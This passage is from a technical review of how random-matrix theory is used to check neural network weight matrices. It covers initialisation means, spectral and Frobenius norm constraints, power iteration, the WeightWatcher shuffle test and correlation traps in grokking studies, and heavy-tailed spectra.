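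Lee and colleagues also propose an orthogonal matrix with a deliberately nonzero mean. They drew 5000 random 64×64 orthogonal matrices, used each as the middle layer of a small ReLU network, and trained the network on one image of each handwritten digit. Test accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 with the sum of the matrix's entries. They therefore construct the matrix with the largest possible sum, which maps the all-ones direction of the input onto that of the output. For the shape of A, its average entry is 1/1024, giving a mean strength of 1, but every singular value is still 1, so its spectral and Frobenius norms are the same as those of any other orthogonal matrix of that shape. The sum for a random 64×64 orthogonal matrix has a standard deviation of about 8 and the largest possible sum is 64, so the correlation alone does not establish that the largest sum is best. However, the new matrix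 beat the usual initialisers in their direct tests on small image and tabular datasets.

### The case for the Frobenius norm

Fixing the Frobenius norm instead of the spectral norm amounts to fixing the typical gain. An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training*, derive a radius for each norm from a Gaussian initial matrix:

- With ‖W‖_F = r√m, the mean squared output is r² times the mean squared input, on average over the random weights.
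- With ‖W‖ = r√(m/n), the RMS size of the output is never more than r times that of the input.

At r = 1, the first is LeCun's rule, up to tiny fluctuations in the Frobenius norm, and the second is the target used above. The ratio of the two norms is known in advance for a fresh Gaussian matrix, so at initialisation the choice of norm only changes σ by a constant factor that depends on the matrix's shape.

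The Frobenius norm takes less computation than the spectral norm and is less sensitive to a mean. If A has μ = σ, rescaling it to restore its Frobenius norm to 32 makes the random part too small by a factor of only √2, compared with 16 for the spectral norm. However, fixing the Frobenius norm at 32 still allows the spectral norm of A to grow as large as 32. An and colleagues found no sign of such growth in their training runs, where the squared spectral norm stayed within a moderate factor of the average squared singular value.

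Yang and colleagues object to scaling updates by the Frobenius norm. Suppose every update has 1% of the Frobenius norm of the weights, which is 0.32 for A. If the update has rank one, its spectral norm is also 0.32, or 16% of A's spectral norm. At a width of 4096 it would be 32%. Because this percentage grows like √n, the best learning rate should fall like 1/√n. The argument does not apply to Muon, whose updates have full rank, but it should apply to Adam.

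Wen and colleagues held the Frobenius norms of weights and updates fixed and varied the width from 128 to 2048. The theory predicts that the best learning rate should fall by a factor of four over this range, but with both Adam and Muon it varied by a factor of only about 1.4, a single step on their grid of learning rates. One possible explanation is that gradient noise gives real updates a higher rank than the theory assumes. When they did not fix the norms, the best learning rate varied by a factor of two to four across their tests of width and depth.

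*Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) points out that returning the matrix to its fixed norm, as Wen and colleagues do, has the side effect of multiplying both the old weights and the new update by a factor that depends on the current step. When the update is perpendicular to the weights, this factor is very close to 1 (0.99995 for a learning rate of 0.01). If the update has a component along the weights, the factor moves further from 1, and the learning rate alone no longer determines how far the weights turn.

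An and colleagues compared the two norms most directly, training the same models with the same optimiser on both kinds of sphere. In a 330-million-parameter model without the usual learnable normalisation layers, the best loss was 2.739 with a fixed spectral norm, 2.758 with a fixed Frobenius norm and 2.813 with ordinary Muon, which diverged at the highest learning rate. The difference between the two spheres was smaller than the improvement of either over ordinary Muon.

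With the normalisation layers restored, the difference nearly vanished. As r varied from 1 to 5 in a model with 600 million parameters, the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) ranged from 15.28 to 15.31 with the spectral norm and from 15.30 to 15.33 with the Frobenius norm. This fivefold change in the scale of the weights had hardly any effect because the learned gains in the normalisation layers shrank as the weights grew. Only the spectral norm with r = 0.5 was noticeably worse, at 15.43.

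For a square matrix and an update with equal singular values, the same learning rate produces a relative change about twice as large on the spectral sphere as on the Frobenius sphere, because a Gaussian matrix on the spectral sphere has half the size for the same r. Consistent with this, the best learning rate in the runs with 240 million parameters was 0.008 for the spectral norm and 0.016 for the Frobenius norm. The best radii for the larger model, r = 2 for the spectral norm and r = 1 for the Frobenius norm, also agree, since both give σ = 1/√n for a square Gaussian matrix.

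## Measuring a real matrix and explaining departures

A norm on its own rarely shows what is wrong with a matrix. If A has a spectral norm of 3.5, the cause could be a mean of σ/10, a standard deviation 75% too large, one very large entry or a strong learned direction. A few measurements that take less computation can usually distinguish these causes.

First compute the average entry and the standard deviation s of the entries. Then compute the Frobenius norm. It satisfies ‖W‖_F² = mn(average² + s²), so it adds no information, but it catches mistakes in the first two numbers. Next find the largest absolute entry, and finally the top few singular values. For a fresh draw of A, the results should be:

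| Quantity | Expected value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Average entry | 0 | 0.00003 |
| Standard deviation of the entries | 0.03125 | 0.00002 |
| Frobenius norm | 32 | 0.022 |
| Largest absolute entry | 0.157 | 0.008 |
| Spectral norm | 1.992 | 0.008 |
| Second singular value | 1.979 | 0.006 |

The largest entry is about five times σ because A has a million entries. Tracy–Widom theory gives the spread of the singular values. A network has dozens of weight matrices, so some measurements will be two or three standard deviations off by chance. Five standard deviations is a safer threshold for suspecting a problem. If the intended σ is unknown, s can replace it in the predictions.

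### Computing the top singular values

For a matrix the size of A, a full singular value decomposition takes about a second on an ordinary computer. For large matrices, power iteration takes less computation. It starts from a random unit vector x, and each round multiplies x by W, then by Wᵀ, and rescales the result to length 1. After each round, ‖Wx‖ is the current estimate of the spectral norm.

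Each round multiplies the component of x along the ith right singular vector by s_i², so the ratio of the second component to the first is multiplied by (s₂/s₁)². In A the top two singular values differ by only about 0.013, so this factor is 0.987, and it takes about 500 rounds to make the ratio a thousand times smaller. With μ = σ/10, the top singular value is 3.51 and the second is still about 1.99, so the factor is 0.32 and six rounds are enough.

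The norm estimate converges sooner than the vector, because any mixture of the top few singular vectors gives nearly the right norm. For a square Gaussian matrix with σ²n = 1, the squared estimate after k rounds is the average of s^(4k+2) over the singular values divided by the average of s^(4k). Both averages are Catalan numbers, and their ratio is

4 − 3/(k + 1).

This holds while k is well below n^(2/3), which is about 100 for A. For larger k, the individual singular values near the edge begin to matter.

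| Rounds | Estimate for A, μ = 0 | Estimate for A, μ = σ/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 2.96 |
| 4 | 1.84 | 3.51 |
| 10 | 1.93 | 3.51 |
| 20 | 1.96 | 3.51 |
| True norm | 1.99 | 3.51 |

The right-hand column assumes a start vector with a typical overlap with the top singular vector. After 20 rounds, the estimate for the zero-mean matrix is still more than three standard deviations too low, which could be mistaken for a real departure. An estimate that settles within a few rounds is a sign of an outlier. Lanczos methods converge faster at the edge because they combine the vectors from all the rounds instead of keeping only the last. Standard numerical libraries include them.

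### What each mismatch suggests

The next table shows how several faults would appear in a matrix with A's shape. The last column gives the spectral norm after shuffling, which moves all the entries to random positions.

| Version of A | Average entry, in standard errors | Standard deviation of entries | Largest entry, in standard deviations | ‖W‖ | ‖W‖ after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
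| As intended | under 3 | 0.0313 | 5 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| PyTorch's default uniform weights | under 3 | 0.0180 | 1.7 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| μ = σ/10 | 102 | 0.0313 | 5 | 3.51 | 3.51 |
| One entry set to 4 | under 3 | 0.0315 | 127 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Half the rows zero, the rest scaled by √2 | under 3 | 0.0313 | 7 | 2.41 | 1.99 |
| Entries sorted | under 3 | 0.0313 | 5 | 32.0 | 1.99 |
| Random orthogonal matrix | under 3 | 0.0313 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.99 |

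A wrong variance changes the standard deviation and both norms by the same factor, which often indicates the mistake. A measured-to-expected ratio of √2 suggests that the code used He's rule instead of LeCun's, and 0.577 suggests that someone set the half-width of a uniform distribution to the intended standard deviation. For a rectangular layer, a ratio of √(m/n) or its inverse suggests that someone swapped fan-in and fan-out.

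In the last three rows of the table, every statistic of the individual entries is as expected, or nearly so, but the spectral norm is not. Shuffling the entries returns it to the expected value, so the cause is how the entries are arranged. Unequal variances show up in the row and column lengths. If those lengths are also as expected, the entries are dependent, either because of how the software built the matrix or because training has given it structure.

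### Finding and removing a mean

A matrix can get a non-zero mean by accident if we call a generator of uniform numbers between 0 and 1 instead of a Gaussian one. If we then divide by 32, as for A, the entries have mean 1/64 and standard deviation 0.0090. The Frobenius norm is 18.5 instead of 32, so the weights look too small, but the spectral norm is 16.0, eight times its expected value.

Constraining the signs of the weights has a similar effect. Some models allow only non-negative weights, for example to guarantee that the output never falls when an input rises. Taking the absolute value of every entry of A leaves the Frobenius norm unchanged, but gives the entries a mean of 0.80σ and raises the spectral norm to about 25.5. In some models of the brain, each input is either excitatory or inhibitory, so all the weights in a column have the same sign. The spectral norm is still about 25.5,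 because flipping the sign of a column does not change any singular value, but the average entry is close to zero if the two types are equally common.

Training can also produce a nonzero mean. If a layer's input h comes from a ReLU, the entries of h are never negative, so the gradient step −η·g·hᵀ for a single example shifts the average of row i by an amount proportional to g_i. The average of the whole matrix also shifts, unless the entries of g sum to zero.

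Averaging the entries can detect a much smaller constant mean than inspecting the spectrum can. A mean produces an outlier singular value only when it is more than (mn)^(1/4) standard errors of the average from zero, which is 32 for A and 45 for B and C. In A, a mean of σ/200 is five standard errors from zero but has no visible effect on the top singular value.

Row or column means can cancel in the overall average, so it helps to check the rows and columns separately. Multiplying W by the unit vector v with equal entries gives the row sums up to a constant factor. For a fresh draw of A, ‖Wv‖ should be 1 ± 0.022. If each row has its own mean, and the matrix of means has strength θ, then ‖Wv‖² is about 1 + θ². The excess reaches five standard deviations at θ ≈ 0.47, about half the outlier threshold. The same test on Wᵀ covers the columns. If the signs of the means vary along both rows and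 columns, the pattern can be detected only from the singular values, not by either of these tests.

Once a test has found a mean, subtract it and measure again. With μ = σ/10, subtracting the average returns the norm of A from 3.51 to 1.99. If the norm stays high, something else is producing the outlier, and the top singular vectors can help to identify it:

- With a constant mean, both vectors are nearly constant. For μ = σ/10, each has a squared dot product of 0.90 with the all-ones direction, compared with about 0.001 for a zero-mean matrix.
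- With a single entry of 4, each vector has about 94% of its squared length in one coordinate.
- If the entries of A are sorted row by row, the right vector is nearly constant, but the left vector runs from positive to negative.

Just above the outlier threshold, these vectors are a more sensitive sign of a mean than the norm is.

### The shuffle test

WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that assesses trained networks from their weights alone, looks for signs of overfitting by shuffling the entries of a layer's weight matrix. It computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW (suitably scaled) for the shuffled matrix W and fits a Marchenko–Pastur bulk to them. It then counts the eigenvalues that lie above the fitted edge by more than a Tracy–Widom margin. Its developers call these outliers correlation traps.

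The name is misleading, because shuffling destroys the correlations between entries. The spectrum of the shuffled matrix depends only on which values occur and how often, apart from the randomness of the shuffle. Shuffling therefore preserves a constant mean exactly and keeps every huge entry, but it destroys a learned direction spread evenly over the matrix. For example, adding to A a rank-one matrix of strength 3.2, whose entries are all ±σ/10 with balanced signs, raises the norm to 3.51, and shuffling then lowers it to about 2.00.

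Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, applied the test to networks they trained for far longer than usual. Grokking is a jump in test accuracy that some networks show long after they have fitted their training data. The first network had three layers, with 200 units in each hidden layer, and learned to classify handwritten digits from only 1,000 images. Its initial weights were eight times as large as PyTorch's default. The second was a small transformer that learned addition modulo a fixed number.

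The digit network's test accuracy began to fall after about a million steps and had reached about 50% by ten million, although training accuracy stayed near 100%. Prakash and Martin call this phase anti-grokking. Their abstract describes a fall to chance, but chance for ten digits would be 10%. In the transformer, test accuracy averaged 97% in the grokking phase and 68% in the anti-grokking phase. The test detected no traps in the first two phases of either network. In the last phase, it detected an average of 7.5 in the first layer of the digit network and 1 in the second, and between 3 and 7 in each of the transformer's eight matrices. With weight decay, the digit network lost much less accuracy and had only 2 traps in the first layer and 1 in the second.

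Prakash and Martin attributed the traps to perturbations that cause a large shift in the mean of the weights, but they do not report subtracting the mean in the appendices on validating the traps. Their examples do not support this explanation. The most extreme weight in the first layer, −14.78, moves the mean of the 156,800 entries by only 0.0001, which is about a quarter of a standard error if the other weights have kept their initial spread.

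The control appears in a follow-up, *Detecting Overfitting in Neural Networks During Long-Horizon Grokking Using Random Matrix Theory* (Prakash and Martin, 2026). For one anti-grokking checkpoint of the digit network, it gives the total number of outliers in the three layers, averaged over 50 shuffles:

| Change before shuffling | Outliers |
|---|---|
| None | 38.2 ± 2.4 |
| Subtract each layer's mean | 36.4 ± 1.8 |
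| Adjust the largest weights slightly | 37.6 ± 2.4 |
| Set the largest weights to zero | 22.8 ± 3.6 |

In the last two rows, the number of weights changed in each layer equals the number of traps in that layer. The slight adjustment has the same Frobenius norm as the edit that would remove the traps.

The mean therefore explains very few of these outliers, as theory predicts, because a constant mean can produce at most one outlier per matrix, or three in this network. The drop from 38.2 to 36.4 is about what we would see if the mean produced an outlier in two of the three layers. The control does not show whether the mean is the cause when a layer has a single trap, as the second layer of the digit network often does. A constant mean would also produce one outlier, so those layers need a separate check.

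Large entries explain more of the departures. Prakash and Martin prove in the first study that a single entry larger than the bulk edge, σ(√m + √n), guarantees an outlier after shuffling. They also give this edge as the exact threshold for a rank-one perturbation, but that threshold is σ(mn)^(1/4), which is at most half as large. For a matrix like A, the threshold is 1 and the edge is 2. The first layer of the digit network started with σ = 0.165, so its threshold was 3.3 and its edge was 7.0. If the spread of the other weights has not changed much, the largest positive weight, 5.67, produces an outlier even though it is below the edge.

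Setting the largest weights to zero still left 22.8 outliers, and in the follow-up Prakash and Martin conclude that the traps are more complex than a few large weights. But with the mean removed, a shuffled matrix can differ from a Gaussian one only in the distribution of its values. The remaining outliers could come from a larger number of moderately large entries, too few per row to average out. This is consistent with another control, in which they drew each entry independently from the layer's own values instead of shuffling. They found almost the same number of traps in the anti-grokking phase, 33.8 compared with 34.0 from shuffling. But no simple summary of the values works equally well. The kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are, tracked overfitting in their language-model experiment but not in modular addition.

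The trap counts need some caution. They vary widely between runs, with 7.5 traps in one layer in one case and 38 in three layers in another. The digit network's last layer has only ten singular values, which is too few for a reliable fit to the bulk, and in one set of runs the test flagged an average of 5.5 of them.

In the follow-up, Prakash and Martin also tested whether the traps do harm. To remove a trap, they edited the corresponding singular component of the shuffled matrix and then moved the entries back to their original positions. They trained the digit network for another 3,000 epochs, starting from a test accuracy of 50.3%. Accuracy rose to 50.8% with ordinary training, 58.9% with repeated edits to the largest weights, and 64.5% with repeated trap removal. Removing some traps made the network worse, so not every trap is harmful. They also found traps in OpenAI's open-weight models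 gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but did not test the effects of those traps.

One of their checks is useful for comparing any spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur law. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and its textbook p-values assume independent observations. Singular values are not independent. They repel one another, so they follow the limiting law much more closely than independent draws would. In 1,000 simulated 200×784 Gaussian matrices, every textbook p-value was above 0.99. A p-value near 1 therefore doesn't show an unusually good fit, and a moderate one may hide a real departure. Comparing the gap with those of simulated Gaussian matrices of the same shape avoids the problem. By this comparison, the first layer of the digit network was consistent with a Gaussian matrix before and during grokking (p = 0.11 and 0.94), but in the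 anti-grokking phase its gap was larger than in all 1,000 simulations.

### Outliers that training creates

Training usually creates outliers without creating a mean. Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, study the first few gradient steps in a two-layer network whose second layer stays fixed. With inputs along the rows, the first-layer matrix after these steps is approximately

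W₀ + (ηb/p)·(Xᵀy)·aᵀ,

where η is the total learning rate in their scaling, b the average slope of the activation function, p the number of examples, X the matrix of inputs, y the labels and a the second-layer weights. The added term has rank one. Its entries average to about zero, since those of a do, so only the spectrum can reveal it.

Its strength follows from the length of Xᵀy/p, which combines a true signal with sampling noise. Suppose the layer is square, there are as many examples as inputs, the labels are noiseless, and both the activation function and the target are nearly linear. The strength is then about η√2 and the outlier threshold is 1, so an outlier appears once η exceeds about 0.71. In this example, half of the squared strength comes from sampling noise, so an outlier in the weights does not prove that the network has learned something that generalises.

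Over longer training, the updates come to depend on the initial weights, because every signal and gradient passes through them. The usual outlier formula assumes independence, so it can then be badly wrong. For example, suppose we add c·(Av)vᵀ to A for some unit input v, which multiplies the output for v by 1 + c. The added matrix has norm about c. If it were independent of A, it would produce an outlier only for c above 1. Because it amplifies A's existing output for v, the threshold is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and at c = 1 the spectral norm of the sum is about 2.31 rather than the 2 predicted under independence.

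Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, derive a general condition for outliers under such dependent updates. For a wide network, they compute how the update vectors correlate across steps and how strongly these vectors respond to the initial weights. These quantities form a matrix that depends on a trial value z, and the outliers are the values of z at which its determinant is zero. The condition gives the training step at which the first outlier leaves the bulk. In deep linear networks, both this step and the later growth of the outlier varied much less with width under μP than under the neural tangent parametrisation.

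Lauditi and colleagues found the pattern that this theory predicts in image classifiers trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The bulk stayed where it was at initialisation, while a few singular values moved out of it in nearly the same way at widths from 256 to 2048. The pattern broke down on larger tasks. In a network trained on ImageNet, the bulk shifted towards smaller values and grew a tail beyond its old edge. Language models trained on four billion tokens departed from the initial law even more clearly. The likely reason is that these tasks have more outputs, each of which can contribute its own direction to the updates. A language model of width 768 with a vocabulary of about 50,000 has far more outputs than dimensions, so the updates can change the whole spectrum. In a linear network with this many outputs, a single gradient step is enough to deform the bulk, but the theory does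 not yet cover further steps.

### Where to draw the line in a trained matrix

Counting outliers in a trained matrix requires an estimate of σ for the part that still looks random. The standard deviation of all the entries is too large because it includes the learned part. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) compares two ways to estimate σ from the bulk. One matches the middle 60% of the singular values to the quantiles of the Marchenko–Pastur law. The other smooths the histogram and fits the law's density to the curve. Both then set the threshold at the bulk edge plus a Tracy–Widom margin, chosen so that the largest singular value of a pure-noise matrix exceeds the threshold 10% of the time. For A the threshold would be 2.003.

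The two methods gave similar counts. In the second layer of a network trained on handwritten digits, the counts were 20 and 17 outliers among 512 singular values. For the same layer trained on CIFAR-10, where the bulk fitted less well, they were 95 and 112. In the first two fully connected layers of the image classifier AlexNet, both methods gave 10 or 11 outliers on either dataset. Both datasets have ten classes, which is consistent with the idea that the number of outputs limits the number of outliers.

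Nishikawa and colleagues judge a threshold by estimating how closely the singular vectors whose singular values exceed it match those of the underlying signal, using the overlap formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi. They evaluate the formulas numerically when σ is not 1, but dividing the matrix by σ first gives a closed form. The two thresholds scored almost equally well. In one test on the digits, removing the singular values inside the bulk lowered accuracy from 98.3% to 94.2%, so the bulk was not pure noise.

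### Outliers or heavy tails

Charles Martin, who developed WeightWatcher, instead describes learning as replacing the bulk and its sharp edge with a heavy tail. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) model the eigenvalue density of WᵀW in a well-trained layer as a power law, λ^(−α), and argue that α = 2 marks the boundary between good generalisation and overfitting.

A matrix can have a heavy-tailed spectrum without heavy-tailed entries. Shuffling the entries tests for this because it keeps their values but removes their arrangement. When the digit network performed best, its first layer had a fitted α of 3.6, but its shuffled spectrum matched the Marchenko–Pastur law, so the tail came from the arrangement of the weights. In the anti-grokking phase, α fell to 0.9 and the shuffled spectrum no longer matched the law, so the values of the weights had changed as well.

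The same experiments only partly support the special role of α = 2. Prakash and Martin found that α averaged 2.9, not 2, over the first two layers at peak accuracy. Overfitting lowered α in the digit network but raised it to about 3.1 in the embedding layer of the modular addition network. A tail exponent is also hard to estimate from a layer with 200 singular values, because the result depends strongly on where the tail is assumed to begin.

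Statistical tests have found evidence against heavy tails in small networks. Nishikawa and colleagues chose three types of network for which Thamm, Staats and Rosenow had already rejected a power law. They repeated the test on the fully connected layers of their own AlexNet and again rejected the power law. But Martin's claim mainly concerns larger networks, which these tests do not cover. Results from Lauditi and colleagues' language models show that a fixed bulk with a few outliers fails to describe the spectrum at larger scale, though a deformed bulk need not follow a power law.

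The Marchenko-Pastur distribution can also fit some layers of a network much better than others. Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, show two matrices from the same trained vision transformer. In one, 99.73% of the spectrum lies in the fitted bulk, and the fit is almost perfect. In the other, only 73% does, and the fit is poor. They therefore use the quality of the fit to decide how many weights to remove from each layer. With half the weights removed, accuracy was 83.3% with this method and 82.6% with a simpler one that treats everything below the bulk edge as removable. The original network's accuracy was 85.1%.
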